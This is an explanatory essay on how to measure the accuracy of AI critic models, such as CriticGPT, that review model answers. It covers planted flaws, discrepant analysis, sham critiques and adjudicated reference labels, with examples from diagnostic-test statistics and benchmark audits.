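The contractor who planted a bug usually also ranked the critiques of it for the training data. One of those critiques came from the contractor's own description of the bug, and contractors typically rated it higher than independent raters did. Planting a bug therefore makes it possible to check objectively whether a critique caught it, but the overall ranking still depends on who does the ranking.

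Earlier raters had caught all of the naturally occurring bugs, which were less severe than the planted ones and easier for human reviewers to catch. Good results on those bugs are therefore weak evidence that a critic can find what people miss.

Planted flaws can test for errors that raters would miss, because making a flaw takes less skill than finding it. Someone who would never notice one wrong date in a 3,000-word text can easily change a date. This avoids the circular definition for flaws that people overlook but recognise when they see them. It doesn't help with flaws that the person planting them wouldn't recognise, because nobody deliberately plants an error they believe is correct.

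### Why recall is only half the test

A critic that flagged every sentence would catch almost every planted flaw. McAleese and colleagues found a milder version of this in experiments with CriticGPT, where critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

Recall on injected errors can also undervalue a good critic that makes few comments. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) notes this possibility for two of the systems it tested, which give only their five to ten most important comments on a paper. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research papers with planted errors, addressed this by limiting every model to ten excerpts and capping their length. The limit makes recall easier to compare between models, but if one excerpt contains the planted error, the score doesn't show whether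 the other nine contain real errors.

An answer with no planted flaw can still have flaws of its own, so counting every critique of such answers as spurious could overstate the false alarm rate. Xi and colleagues warn that a model could lose credit for finding a genuine mistake in a paper instead of the planted one. To make this less likely, they used papers that had passed peer review. Model-written summaries have had no such screening, and in the 2022 experiment even unaided raters criticised more than half of the model's ordinary summaries.

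In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and planted a flaw in the method in a copy of each. They then had a language model choose the sounder version. The original can have other faults, because both versions share them. The answer key requires only that the edit made the copy worse.

Raters could compare, with and without a critic's help, two versions of a summary in the same way. A spurious critique that led them to reject the better version would then count against the critic, which doesn't happen when a study measures only recall. Spurious critiques that didn't change the rater's choice would still go unnoticed.

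### Planted and natural flaws

Recall on planted flaws is a good guide to recall on natural ones only if the two sets are similar. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that, in one set of papers with injected errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 80% of one type of error but only 22% of another. If four-fifths of the errors in a test were of the easier type and the rest of the harder type, its recall would be about 68%. With the proportions reversed, the same critic's recall would be about 34%.

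A study could correct for this by weighting each type of flaw by how often it occurs naturally. But someone would first have to count the natural flaws of each type, including those people overlook, which is the task planting flaws was meant to avoid.

The most direct comparison for written text comes from the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) categorized the errors reported in 234 published corrections. They then imitated seven of these categories by replacing words or numbers in other articles, such as a name, a date or a unit. GPT-5.4 had to mark the incorrect words without looking anything up. The researchers scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

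GPT-5.4 scored 52.0% on the planted errors and 16.9% on 147 real ones. When it only had to identify the sentence containing the error, the scores were 43.8% and 10.6%. The gap remained even though the planted errors imitated the form of the real ones, which could all be fixed by replacing a word. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that the real errors required more background knowledge and followed more complex patterns.

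How each set was collected probably explains part of the gap. The real errors had all gotten past the newspaper's pre-publication checks, which had probably caught the easiest ones. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study were selected in the opposite way, since a rater had to catch each one before it could enter the set. Because natural flaws were harder than planted ones at Nikkei and easier at OpenAI, no single correction can convert recall on planted flaws into recall on natural ones.

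Making planted flaws look realistic isn't enough to solve this. In *CLFEC* (2026), a study of errors in Chinese professional writing, two annotators each judged 71.5% of the benchmark's errors to be natural. But they also labelled 10.5% and 20.5% of the real errors as artificial, so their judgments of naturalness were unreliable.

In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of the programs written by a language model for students' work, and rated the model's errors as more plausible than real students' errors (4.27 against 3.78 on average). The model mostly produced clean, single-purpose mistakes of the kind found in textbooks, while real students' mistakes were messier and more varied. Each planted flaw can therefore look convincing even when the whole set represents natural flaws poorly.

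### When language models plant the flaws

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs were quite different from ChatGPT's natural mistakes. They suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might make them closer to the mistakes a model makes by itself. Several later studies have used models to insert flaws, mainly to produce far more of them.

In *FLAWS*, a model first lists the main claims of a research paper. For each claim, it changes one or more passages to introduce an error that undermines the claim, and explains the error. A fresh copy of the model then removes edits that are invalid or too easy. Finally, the researchers discard any error that the same model can find when it reads the altered paper. Of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 generated, 468 (about 5%) passed all the filters and technical checks.

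On the finished benchmark, the best model found the planted error in 39.1% of papers with ten attempts. The researchers had filtered out the easier errors, so the score depends on that filtering as well as the model's ability, and it doesn't estimate how many errors the model would find in ordinary papers.

People still have to check that the inserted flaws are real. Xi and colleagues had 59 errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59 from GPT-5 examined by researchers, who judged 53 of the Gemini errors and 57 of the GPT-5 errors valid. The rest only restated assumptions, reframed simplifications or drew attention to limitations that the paper already had. A human validation study in *Tampered ML* found 86% of items valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 91%.

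Filtering for difficulty can increase the share of disputed flaws. Ebadian and colleagues removed items that some of their models answered correctly whichever version came first. Models can do this reliably when one version is worse, but they have no sound basis for choosing when the planted flaw isn't a flaw. The filter therefore tends to remove valid items and keep doubtful ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both orders for 77.9% of the remaining items, and some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key.

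A planted flaw can also be real but easy to spot for the wrong reason. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 conference papers. Human raters examined 50 of them and found that 34% didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A critic might flag such a passage because it reads badly, without noticing the contradiction. The researchers' scoring partly guards against this, because the review has to identify the contradiction correctly.

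Because there were so many planted flaws, the researchers also used a model, OpenAI's o3, to decide whether a review had found each one. In a check of the scoring, o3 recognised 86.8% of the contradictions that reviews had correctly found. At that rate, a critic that found half the contradictions would appear to find about 43%. The measured recall is too low because o3 misses some correct findings, even though the planted flaws are known with certainty.

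### Critics that learn the planted kind

A critic trained on planted flaws can improve more at finding those flaws than at finding natural ones. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from tampering. McAleese and colleagues tested a version trained with reinforcement learning but without an additional search step, and found that its advantage over ChatGPT was greater on inserted bugs than on naturally occurring ones. They explain that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

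This failure is worrying because the usual test wouldn't reveal it. If the test bugs come from the same contractors and the same procedure as the training bugs, they will lack the same types of error, and a critic that ignores those types won't score any lower. The researchers could see the problem only because they had a second set of bugs from a different source.

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) found a similar pattern in answers to questions about tables, where models sometimes misquote the data. A critic trained on synthetic errors improved when the test used the same model or dataset as its training, but its performance declined on financial questions and on answers from a different type of model. The paper suggests the critic may have learned quirks of the synthetic errors.

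Making the planted errors match natural ones more closely may not be enough to fix this. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) injected errors into worked solutions to train models to correct their own mistakes. In a check on multiplication problems, the injected errors covered 95% to 99% of the models' natural mistakes. The training still failed to produce self-correction. Correcting one's own work is a different task from criticising someone else's, so this is only indirect evidence about critics. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a skill will transfer just because the planted errors cover the right types.

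Training on planted flaws can still be worthwhile. CriticGPT outperformed a comparable version of ChatGPT on natural bugs as well as planted ones, and the critics trained without tampered code did badly on both. But validating a critic trained on planted flaws requires a test on flaws from another source.

### Can someone plant an omission?

Most of these studies plant contradictions, factual errors or flaws of method, because these can usually be checked against something other than the author's opinion. If a summary gives the narrator's age as nineteen, for example, a reader can check the story and find that the narrator is nine. It is harder to prove that an omission is a flaw. An author who deletes a detail from a summary knows that it is missing, but every summary leaves out most of the original text, so whether that detail should have been included may still be a matter of opinion.

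The 2022 experiment included planted omissions, and Saunders and colleagues assumed that all the intended critiques were valid. How safe that assumption is depends on the question the summary answers. In one example, the question asks for the setting of a story about a king, and the summary describes a medieval kingdom but leaves out that the story takes place in the video game *Minecraft*. This detail is hard to dismiss because the question is about the setting. If the question had been about the narrator's opinion of the king, the same omission might have been reasonable.

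An author can also plant an omission that makes the remaining text misleading. If a passage reports that a drug worked in mice and the summary states only that the drug worked, few readers would dispute that the omission is a flaw. In both examples, the missing detail is necessary for reasons other than the author's taste.

Misplaced emphasis is harder to plant, because a summary can have this flaw even when every sentence is true and every important point is present. Most readers would agree that a summary is flawed if it spends half its length on a trivial subplot. But if the distortion is subtle enough to be a useful test, readers may reasonably disagree about whether it is a flaw.

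The studies of other kinds of text had similar trouble with small changes of meaning. Iwamoto and colleagues left out near-synonym errors, although these appeared among the real corrections, because swapping near-synonyms often didn't make the text false. The invalid edits in *FLAWS* also mostly changed the framing, such as by restating an assumption or highlighting a known limitation.

One possible solution is to show independent readers both versions of a summary with the edit marked, ask which is worse, and keep only the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Comparing marked versions is much easier than finding a flaw unprompted, so their answers should be more reliable than ordinary ratings. But this method makes the readers' opinion part of the reference standard again. It also removes the disputed cases, which may include most of the subtle problems of emphasis, and any flaw the readers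 all fail to recognize even when the edit is marked. The remaining pairs can test whether a critic helps raters notice problems that people agree on once they see them, but not whether those people are right about what counts as a flaw.

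## Re-examining the answers a critic has flagged

To test a critic on mistakes that arose naturally rather than planted ones, researchers often have it review answers that raters have already passed. A second person reads each answer the critic flags, along with its objection, and decides whether the critic is right. If so, the researchers count a flaw that the first rater missed.

This design takes little effort, because the second person reads only the flagged answers and knows where to look in each one. The flaws also come from ordinary work, so nobody has to show that they resemble natural ones. But the critic determines which answers get a second look, and the second person reads the critic's argument before giving a verdict.

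### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code, the only subject CriticGPT had been trained to critique. When CriticGPT identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the contractor said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

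The fourfold difference in how often the two groups of contractors caught missed flaws may reflect which answers they reviewed as well as whether they saw critiques. Those who saw critiques, and so had read a case against the answer, reviewed only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The paper describes the others as reviewing answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", with no mention of flags. A full comparison would need a figure for each of the four combinations of these conditions, and the study has two of them.

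| | Contractor sees no critique | Contractor sees the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Answers CriticGPT flagged | not reported | 24% |
| "Flawless" answers in general | 6% | not reported |

The most helpful missing figure is how often contractors find flaws in flagged answers without seeing a critique. If it were 20%, CriticGPT would be good at picking out bad answers, and persuasion couldn't explain this, because these contractors would never have read its critiques. If it were 6%, its flags would have no visible connection to the flaws people find by themselves, and the whole gap would come from reading the critiques. CriticGPT might still have pointed out flaws that people overlook, but the 24% would be only as reliable as the contractors' ability to tell a valid critique from a spurious one.

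The two groups of contractors also seem to have answered different questions. One group judged whether a particular complaint had exposed a serious problem, and the other rated the answer from scratch. People probably give more weight to a complaint in front of them than to a doubt they have to come up with themselves.

McAleese and colleagues also tried reviewing the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest first. This raised the chance of catching a problem and reduced the number of invented ones. But a high score is partly a prediction that contractors will like the critique, valid or not.

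### How a coin flip gains from a second look

Medical researchers call a fuller version of this procedure *discrepant analysis*, or discrepant resolution. A laboratory runs a new test and an old one on the same patients. When the tests disagree, it runs a third test, the *resolver*, and replaces the old test's result if the resolver contradicts that result. The laboratory then measures the new test's accuracy against the corrected results.

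In the example of 1,000 summaries, raters flagged 120 of the 200 flawed summaries and 40 of the sound ones. A critic that flags each summary at random with a probability of one half would have a recall of 50%, both against the 200 flawed summaries and against the raters' 160 flags.

| | Flawed summaries | Sound summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and coin both flag | 60 | 20 |
| Only the raters flag | 60 | 20 |
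| Only the coin flags | 40 | 380 |
| Neither flags | 40 | 380 |

A judge who never makes a mistake re-examines the 500 summaries on which the raters and the coin disagree. The judge confirms 60 of the raters' flags and 40 of the coin's, and clears the rest. The corrected list of flawed summaries includes these 100 and the 80 that both had flagged, which nobody re-examined. The coin flagged 120 of these 180, so its measured recall has risen from 50% to 67%, although it still flags summaries at random.

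Most of this increase comes from the 40 flawed summaries that neither side flagged. They never reach the judge, so they aren't counted as misses for the coin. Adding them to the list would lower its recall to 55% (120 of 220). The rest comes from the 20 sound summaries that both sides flagged, which are counted as correct catches. Removing those as well would return the coin's recall to 50% (100 of 200).

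Many studies of critics re-examine only one kind of disagreement, the answers that raters passed and the critic flagged. The coin flags 420 such summaries, and the judge confirms flaws in 40 of them. One could truthfully report that the coin led to the discovery of 40 flaws that raters had missed. But that is a rate of 9.5%, the same as among the 420 summaries that the raters and the coin both passed. The answers a good critic flags should be flawed much more often than the answers it passes, and re-examining only the flagged answers can't show whether they are.

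### Why methodologists advise against it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, rejects discrepant analysis in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The FDA explains that the method can change a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The measured agreement therefore can't fall, however bad the new test is, and it would rise even if a coin flip replaced the resolver.

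A study with careless judges can make a worthless critic look excellent. In the running example, the critic and the raters initially agree on 50% of summaries. A perfect judge's corrections raise agreement to 56%, while a judge who decides by coin flip raises it to 75%. The critic's measured recall also reaches 88% with the coin-flipping judge, who confirms 210 of the critic's 420 new flags when only 40 deserve it.

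Retesting only the disagreements also overstates a good test's accuracy. In the FDA's example, 51 of 220 patients have a disease, and a new test catches 44 of them (86.3%). It disagrees with the old test on nine patients, and an accurate resolver agrees with the new test on eight. After the corrections, the new test appears to have caught 45 of 46 cases (97.8%), mainly because six patients whom both tests missed now count as healthy. The nine retests show that the new test is right more often when the two disagree, but not how much more accurate it is.

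According to the guidance, researchers also learn nothing useful about accuracy by repeating either of the original tests. The equivalent for critics would be to settle disagreements by asking another rater from the same pool or running the critic again.

Defenders of discrepant analysis have claimed that it usually estimates specificity with less bias than a direct comparison with laboratory culture, an older way of detecting infections. Hadgu (1999) responds to this claim in *Discrepant analysis*, calling the method biased and unscientific. The FDA's numbers lend the defenders' claim some support. The new test's true specificity is 99.4%, and the corrected figure of 100% is closer to this than the 97.2% from the direct comparison. But the test's measured sensitivity, the figure that the developer of a critic most needs to get right, rises from 90.9% to 97.8%, further from the true value.

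Laboratories still use the method. Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, compared a new test for respiratory viruses with an established one on 2,000 swabs. For four viruses, they ran a third test on the samples where the two disagreed and took the majority result as the new standard. The share of positive samples that the new test detected rose for all four, in one case from 93.1% to 100%. The procedure can't lower this share, so the rise isn't evidence that the new test is good.

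A resolver can also count a new test's correct results as errors if only the new test is sensitive enough to detect something. In the same study, the new test detected influenza A in 14 samples where the other two tests found none, so the majority rule counted 14 false alarms. Pryce and colleagues then sequenced the genetic material from those samples, and all 14 contained influenza A sequences. They think the third test failed because there was very little virus, which had also degraded in storage, although they can't completely rule out contamination. A critic's correct critiques can likewise be marked wrong if the person checking them misses the same kinds of flaws the critic was meant to catch.

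### An AI checker of published papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published machine-learning papers. The search covered only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and figures that contradict the text. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second tried to remove the false ones. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper.

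To measure precision, the researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. They confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes in these papers, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of the planted errors.

The paper's authors, who had built the checker, also confirmed the mistakes. The paper doesn't describe blinding, and it's hard to see how blinding could have worked, because every claim they judged came from the checker. They had no claims from human reviewers for comparison and no planted false claims to test their scepticism. A preference for their own system could therefore have raised the 83.2%, and so could reading a confident explanation before looking at the formula.

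How far this could go depends on the type of claim. One reported mistake was that a paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million. The human reviewer agreed, and anyone can check this by looking up the dataset. Whether a mistake is serious is more a matter of opinion. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker labelled 76 as potentially serious and the reviewers labelled 86, but only 62 got that label from both. A critic of summaries makes many claims that are debatable in this way, so 83.2% probably overstates how well its critiques would stand up to an independent check.

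Bianchi and colleagues suggest that their count of mistakes may be too low because the checker misses so many. At a precision of 83.2%, about 3.9 of the 4.66 mistakes reported per paper are real, and a recall of 60% would then imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. This estimate assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones and that the checker is equally precise on all papers. However, the researchers measured precision only on papers with a potentially serious flag, which make up about a quarter to a third of the total.

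### Two benchmarks corrected in 2026

A benchmark's answer key is also a reference standard, and developers often find errors in it when a capable model disagrees with it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of what must have been 350.

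AI systems helped find these errors. In a notice from May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The final share is higher than a third, so either the review went on to find more errors or the total includes less serious ones. Epoch didn't say in the notice whether people would also re-examine the unflagged problems. If they didn't, the new version still has every error that both the AI and the original reviewers missed.

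Human reviewers had already checked for errors, using a better design. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI then ordered second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Before the AI-assisted review, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

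The reviews may have applied different standards for what counts as an error, and the set of problems may have changed between them, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 5% and 42%. Persuasion doesn't explain it well either, because a mathematician can check whether a claimed mistake is real. The most plausible explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. FrontierMath is therefore good evidence that AI flags can expose real flaws in a careful human reference standard, at least where people can verify each flag.

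OpenAI selected items differently when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems in which automated tests decide whether a model's code is correct. Three experts had independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI chose the 500. For the audit, described in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these problems, and they found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them.

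A model helped choose these problems by failing to solve them, not by writing critiques, so persuasion is less of a concern here than selection. The 59.4% applies to just over a quarter of the benchmark, the part where tests that reject correct code were most likely to turn up, because a model can't consistently pass them. If all the other tests were sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept incorrect code, since o3 would appear to solve many of the problems that have them.

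Repairing only the 138 problems and then scoring o3 again would be a form of discrepant analysis, and o3's score would almost certainly rise. OpenAI instead stopped evaluating models on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

### Re-examining agreements as well

The FDA says an estimate can be unbiased only if the resolver is a proper reference standard and examines at least some of the cases on which the two tests agree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified forms of discrepant analysis that send a sample of the agreements to the resolver, but say more research is needed to show whether these remove enough of the bias. Their caution makes sense because the resolver in these studies is often another imperfect test.

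With a reliable judge, the extra work is manageable. In the coin-flip example, the judge could re-examine all 80 summaries that both sides flagged and a random 100 of the 420 that both passed. About 9 or 10 of those 100 will be flawed, which suggests around 40 flaws among the 420, with a standard error of about 11. The coin's estimated recall will then usually fall between 47% and 53%, compared with 67% if the judge looks only at disagreements. The sample also shows that the summaries the coin passed are no better than the ones it flagged.

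Random sampling is the right way to choose answers for re-examination because it protects against bias from the critic's choices, but it doesn't help a judge who can't see the flaws. FrontierMath's second reviews used a random sample, and the reviewers evidently still missed most of the errors.

The judge reads a critique when re-examining a flagged answer but has to search an unflagged one without help. Even a good judge will therefore miss more flaws in the unflagged answers, so the critic's flags will seem better targeted than they are.

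One remedy is to have the critic write a critique of every answer in the sample, including those it would have passed. The search step that McAleese and colleagues added to CriticGPT makes this possible, because it forces CriticGPT to quote part of an answer and comment on it. The study could then show reviewers the critiques for a random half of the flagged answers and a random half of the unflagged ones. That would fill all four cells of the table for the "flawless" answers, with the same kind of reviewer answering the same question in each.

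### Hiding the source of each claim

A judge who knows that a claim came from an AI may trust it too much or too little. Researchers can avoid this by mixing the critic's claims with claims from human raters and hiding who made each one. They should also hide the first rater's verdict, since knowing that a colleague rated the answer flawless gives the judge a reason to reject the critique.

Removing names may not be enough to hide who wrote a critique. In the CriticGPT training data for tampered code, the models' critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or parts of words), while the contractors' averaged 126. A reader who knew both kinds were present could often guess which was which. Splitting each critique into single claims and editing them to a similar length and tone would help, provided the editing doesn't change what they assert.

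*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of another respiratory test, handled its retests well in this respect. An independent laboratory retested the samples whose results conflicted, without knowing the original results. The researchers reported the retest results but didn't use them to reclassify any disagreements in their main analysis. A study of a critic could likewise report how many of the critic's flags a blinded judge upheld and leave the original comparison with the raters unchanged.

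Blinding deals with judges' attitudes towards the source of a critique. It can't protect them from a critique that is wrong but well argued, because they still read the argument.

### Sham critiques

A study can estimate how often raters accept the critic's spurious critiques by also showing them *sham critiques*, which are plausible but known by the researchers to be false. Raters see the shams in the same format as the critic's real critiques and don't know which are which. The share of shams they accept is the estimate.

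The coin-flip critic shows why this number matters. Suppose somebody writes a plausible critique for each of the coin's 420 new flags, correctly describing the flaw in the 40 flawed summaries and inventing one in the 380 sound ones. If the second person accepts 90% of valid critiques and 30% of spurious ones, they will confirm 36 real flaws and 114 invented ones. Although the coin flags summaries at random, its confirmation rate would be 36%, well above CriticGPT's 24%.

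Running the same calculation backwards from the 24% gives possible values for the share of flagged answers with a real, serious flaw. If contractors act on 90% of valid critiques, that share depends on how often they act on spurious ones.

| Assumed acceptance of spurious critiques | Implied share of flagged answers with a real flaw |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 6% |

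In the last row, the flagged answers would be no worse than "flawless" answers in general appeared to be when contractors reviewed them unaided. The acceptance rate for spurious critiques can't have been much higher than in that row. Contractors accepted at most 24% of all the critiques they saw, so if they accept valid critiques at least as readily as spurious ones, they accepted at most 24% of the spurious ones. They therefore weren't simply approving whatever CriticGPT wrote, and a modest experiment could resolve the remaining uncertainty. If contractors accepted 10 of 100 sham critiques, the standard error would be 3 percentage points, and the implied share of real flaws would lie between roughly 14% and 20%.

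Another part of the CriticGPT study suggests that contractors filter out some false critiques and let others through. Contractors wrote code reviews in a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments, and their finished reviews contained invented problems less often than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more often than reviews by unaided contractors.

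This doesn't give an acceptance rate that applies elsewhere. A false comment stayed in the review unless the contractor deleted it, whereas in the 2022 experiment on summaries a rater had to click a button to adopt one. The graders also came from the same pool as the contractors, so any falsehood that fooled both groups wasn't counted. With shams, the researchers know which claims are false before anyone reads them.

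The shams have to be about as convincing as the critic's real mistakes. If a summary correctly gives the narrator's age as nine, "The summary doesn't mention the narrator's age" is useless as a sham because a glance at the summary refutes it. A rater would have to go back to the passage to reject "The narrator is ten by the time the story begins." The most realistic shams would be the critic's own critiques that a careful check has shown to be spurious. In one published sample, CriticGPT raises two specific objections to a short encryption program. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of its comments describes an invented bug, but few people who don't know the encryption library could tell which.

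If half the critiques are shams, raters will soon notice and become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work, which makes the measured acceptance rate too low. A few shams among many real critiques would change their behaviour less. The researchers should also keep the resulting judgements out of any training data, since some will penalise a sound answer for a flaw it doesn't have.

Shams about emphasis, like planted flaws of that kind, are hard to make. If a rater accepts the complaint that a subplot gets too much space, the researchers can't tell whether the complaint misled the rater or was right about the summary. Acceptance rates for factual shams may not carry over to critiques of emphasis, which raters may well accept more readily because nothing in the passage contradicts them outright.

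## Gold labels from repeated, independent review

Researchers can have several people look for flaws in the same answers without the critic's help, then settle their differences by a set procedure, called *adjudication*. The resulting gold labels are finished before anyone compares them with the critic's output, so a false but well-argued critique can't mislead the reviewers or influence the labels used to test the critic.

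### Adjudication step by step

For example, Im (2026) built labels for tau2-bench in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. In this benchmark, language-model agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop, under a written policy. Im wanted to compare four automatic ways of scoring the agents and needed a human reference standard that didn't depend on any of them.

Im and a product manager at the same company, who had no part in designing the study, labelled 120 of the 2,160 recorded conversations. They froze the written guidelines after a practice case. Working alone, each then answered three yes-or-no questions about every conversation: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the customer's data or leave it alone. Their packets contained the policy, the conversation and the agent's changes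 to the database, but not the agent's model, the benchmark's answer key or any automatic verdict.

Im had chosen the 120 conversations partly by how the evaluators disagreed about them, so the verdicts already existed and blinding was essential. The blinding may not have been perfect, since someone who designed the study could probably guess some verdicts from the conversation.

The next step is to compare the separate labels and report how well they agree. This has to happen before adjudication removes the disagreements. In the table, Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

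| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 |
| Did it follow the policy? (first round) | 65.0% | 0.317 |
| Did it follow the policy? (second round) | 74.2% | 0.306 |
| Was it right to change the data or leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.477 |

The second round on policy followed a plan Im had declared in advance. The annotators met once and agreed that an agent complies if the final state complies, even if the agent made and corrected a mistake on the way. Each then relabelled all 120 conversations separately. Raw agreement rose, but kappa didn't, because both annotators now answered "yes" more often. Based on their kappa values, the agreement expected by chance rose from 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. Im had specified it beforehand because kappa can be low when most answers are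 the same. Whether the meeting helped therefore depends on which statistic is used.

After these rounds, 80 of the 360 labels were still in dispute. The annotators settled them in a meeting, kept the original labels on file and wrote a justification for each decision. They were allowed to leave an item unresolved, but never did.

Written justifications let outsiders see which labels rest on a rule the annotators had to choose. During the meeting, for example, the annotators added a rule that an agent must carry out a change the customer has fully confirmed, even if the customer then ends the conversation. The rule affected seven conversations, and a reader who rejects it can find them and change their labels.

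Im also rescored the evaluators on only the 280 labels that had matched before the adjudication meeting. The main conclusions held for handling requests and changing data. The evaluators' ranking on policy changed, so Im makes no claim about it. This check shows whether a result depends on the adjudicators' decisions, and studies of critics could easily copy it.

An undecided category matters more for summaries, where many complaints are about emphasis. Suppose 60 of a critic's 100 critiques match flaws that the adjudicators accepted, 25 match nothing they accepted, and 15 match complaints they left undecided. The critic's precision against these labels is between 60% and 75%. Forcing the adjudicators to decide the remaining 15 would give a single number, but it would hide this uncertainty.

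Researchers also need to decide in advance how to combine labels that differ. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) examines apparent failures of an object-detection system, some of which were correct detections of objects missing from the dataset's labels. The share of apparent failures that counted as valid detections was 63.5% if both annotators had to accept a detection and 75.1% if one was enough. The study's advance plan didn't specify which rule to use.

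### What three raters catch between them

For a summary, each rater writes a list of critiques. The adjudicators can collect every critique, merge the ones that describe the same flaw and rule on each. Keeping only the flaws that a majority of raters reported takes less work, but it discards much of what the extra raters found.

If three raters each catch 60% of flaws and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a flaw is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so together they catch 93.6%. The chance that at least two catch it is (3 × 0.6² × 0.4) + 0.6³, or 64.8%, so a majority vote finds only slightly more flaws than a single rater.

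The majority vote does remove most false alarms. In the running example of 1,000 summaries, 800 are sound and each rater wrongly flags 5% of them. At least one of three raters will flag about 114 sound summaries, while a majority will flag only about 6. The goal of adjudication is to keep the 187 flawed summaries that at least one rater caught and reject the 114 false alarms.

These figures assume that every miss is a *lapse*, a flaw the rater could have noticed but didn't. Suppose instead that 20% of flaws are invisible to everyone and each rater catches 75% of the rest. Each rater still catches 60% overall, so individual scores would be the same in both cases.

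| | One rater | At least one of three | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses are independent lapses | 60% | 93.6% | 64.8% |
| 20% of flaws are invisible to everyone | 60% | 78.8% | 67.5% |

In the second row, the three raters together miss about 42 of the 200 flaws. They miss only 2 or 3 of these through lapses, and the other 40 are in their shared blind spot. More raters from the same pool could find the flaws missed through lapses, but no number of them would find more than 80% of the 200.

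Adjudication can't recover the other 40 either, because nobody brings them to the discussion. A perfect critic had a measured precision of 60% against ordinary raters' flags. If adjudicators accept every real flaw on the list and reject every false one, the critic's measured precision rises to about 94% when all misses are lapses, but only to 79% when the raters share a blind spot.

### Majority and adjudicated labels for retinal images

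Specialists who grade photographs of the retina also have lapses. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared majority and adjudicated labels on 1,813 photographs. Three retina specialists separately graded each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They then discussed the photographs they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

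The consensus labels identified moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. Individual specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of these cases, and their majority vote caught 88.1%. The remaining 25 cases were found only in adjudication, and in 22 of them the majority had seen no disease. Since the specialists discussed only disagreements, at least one of them must have graded each of these photographs differently, and a majority vote would have discarded that dissent.

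If the three specialists' misses were independent, a majority of them would catch about 87%. The observed figure is close to that, so their misses look much like individual lapses. But the comparison can't detect a blind spot that all three share, because the reference is their own consensus. If they all overlooked a lesion, the photograph counts as healthy.

The choice of labels also changed how much an AI model seemed to improve when it received sharper images. The model was scored on the chance that it ranks a photograph showing mild or worse disease above a healthy one. This score rose by only about 1% against the majority labels, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated labels. Sharper images probably helped the model detect small lesions that graders often miss, which did little to raise its score against the majority labels. A critic that gets better at finding subtle flaws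 could also seem to improve very little if researchers score it against a majority vote of raters.

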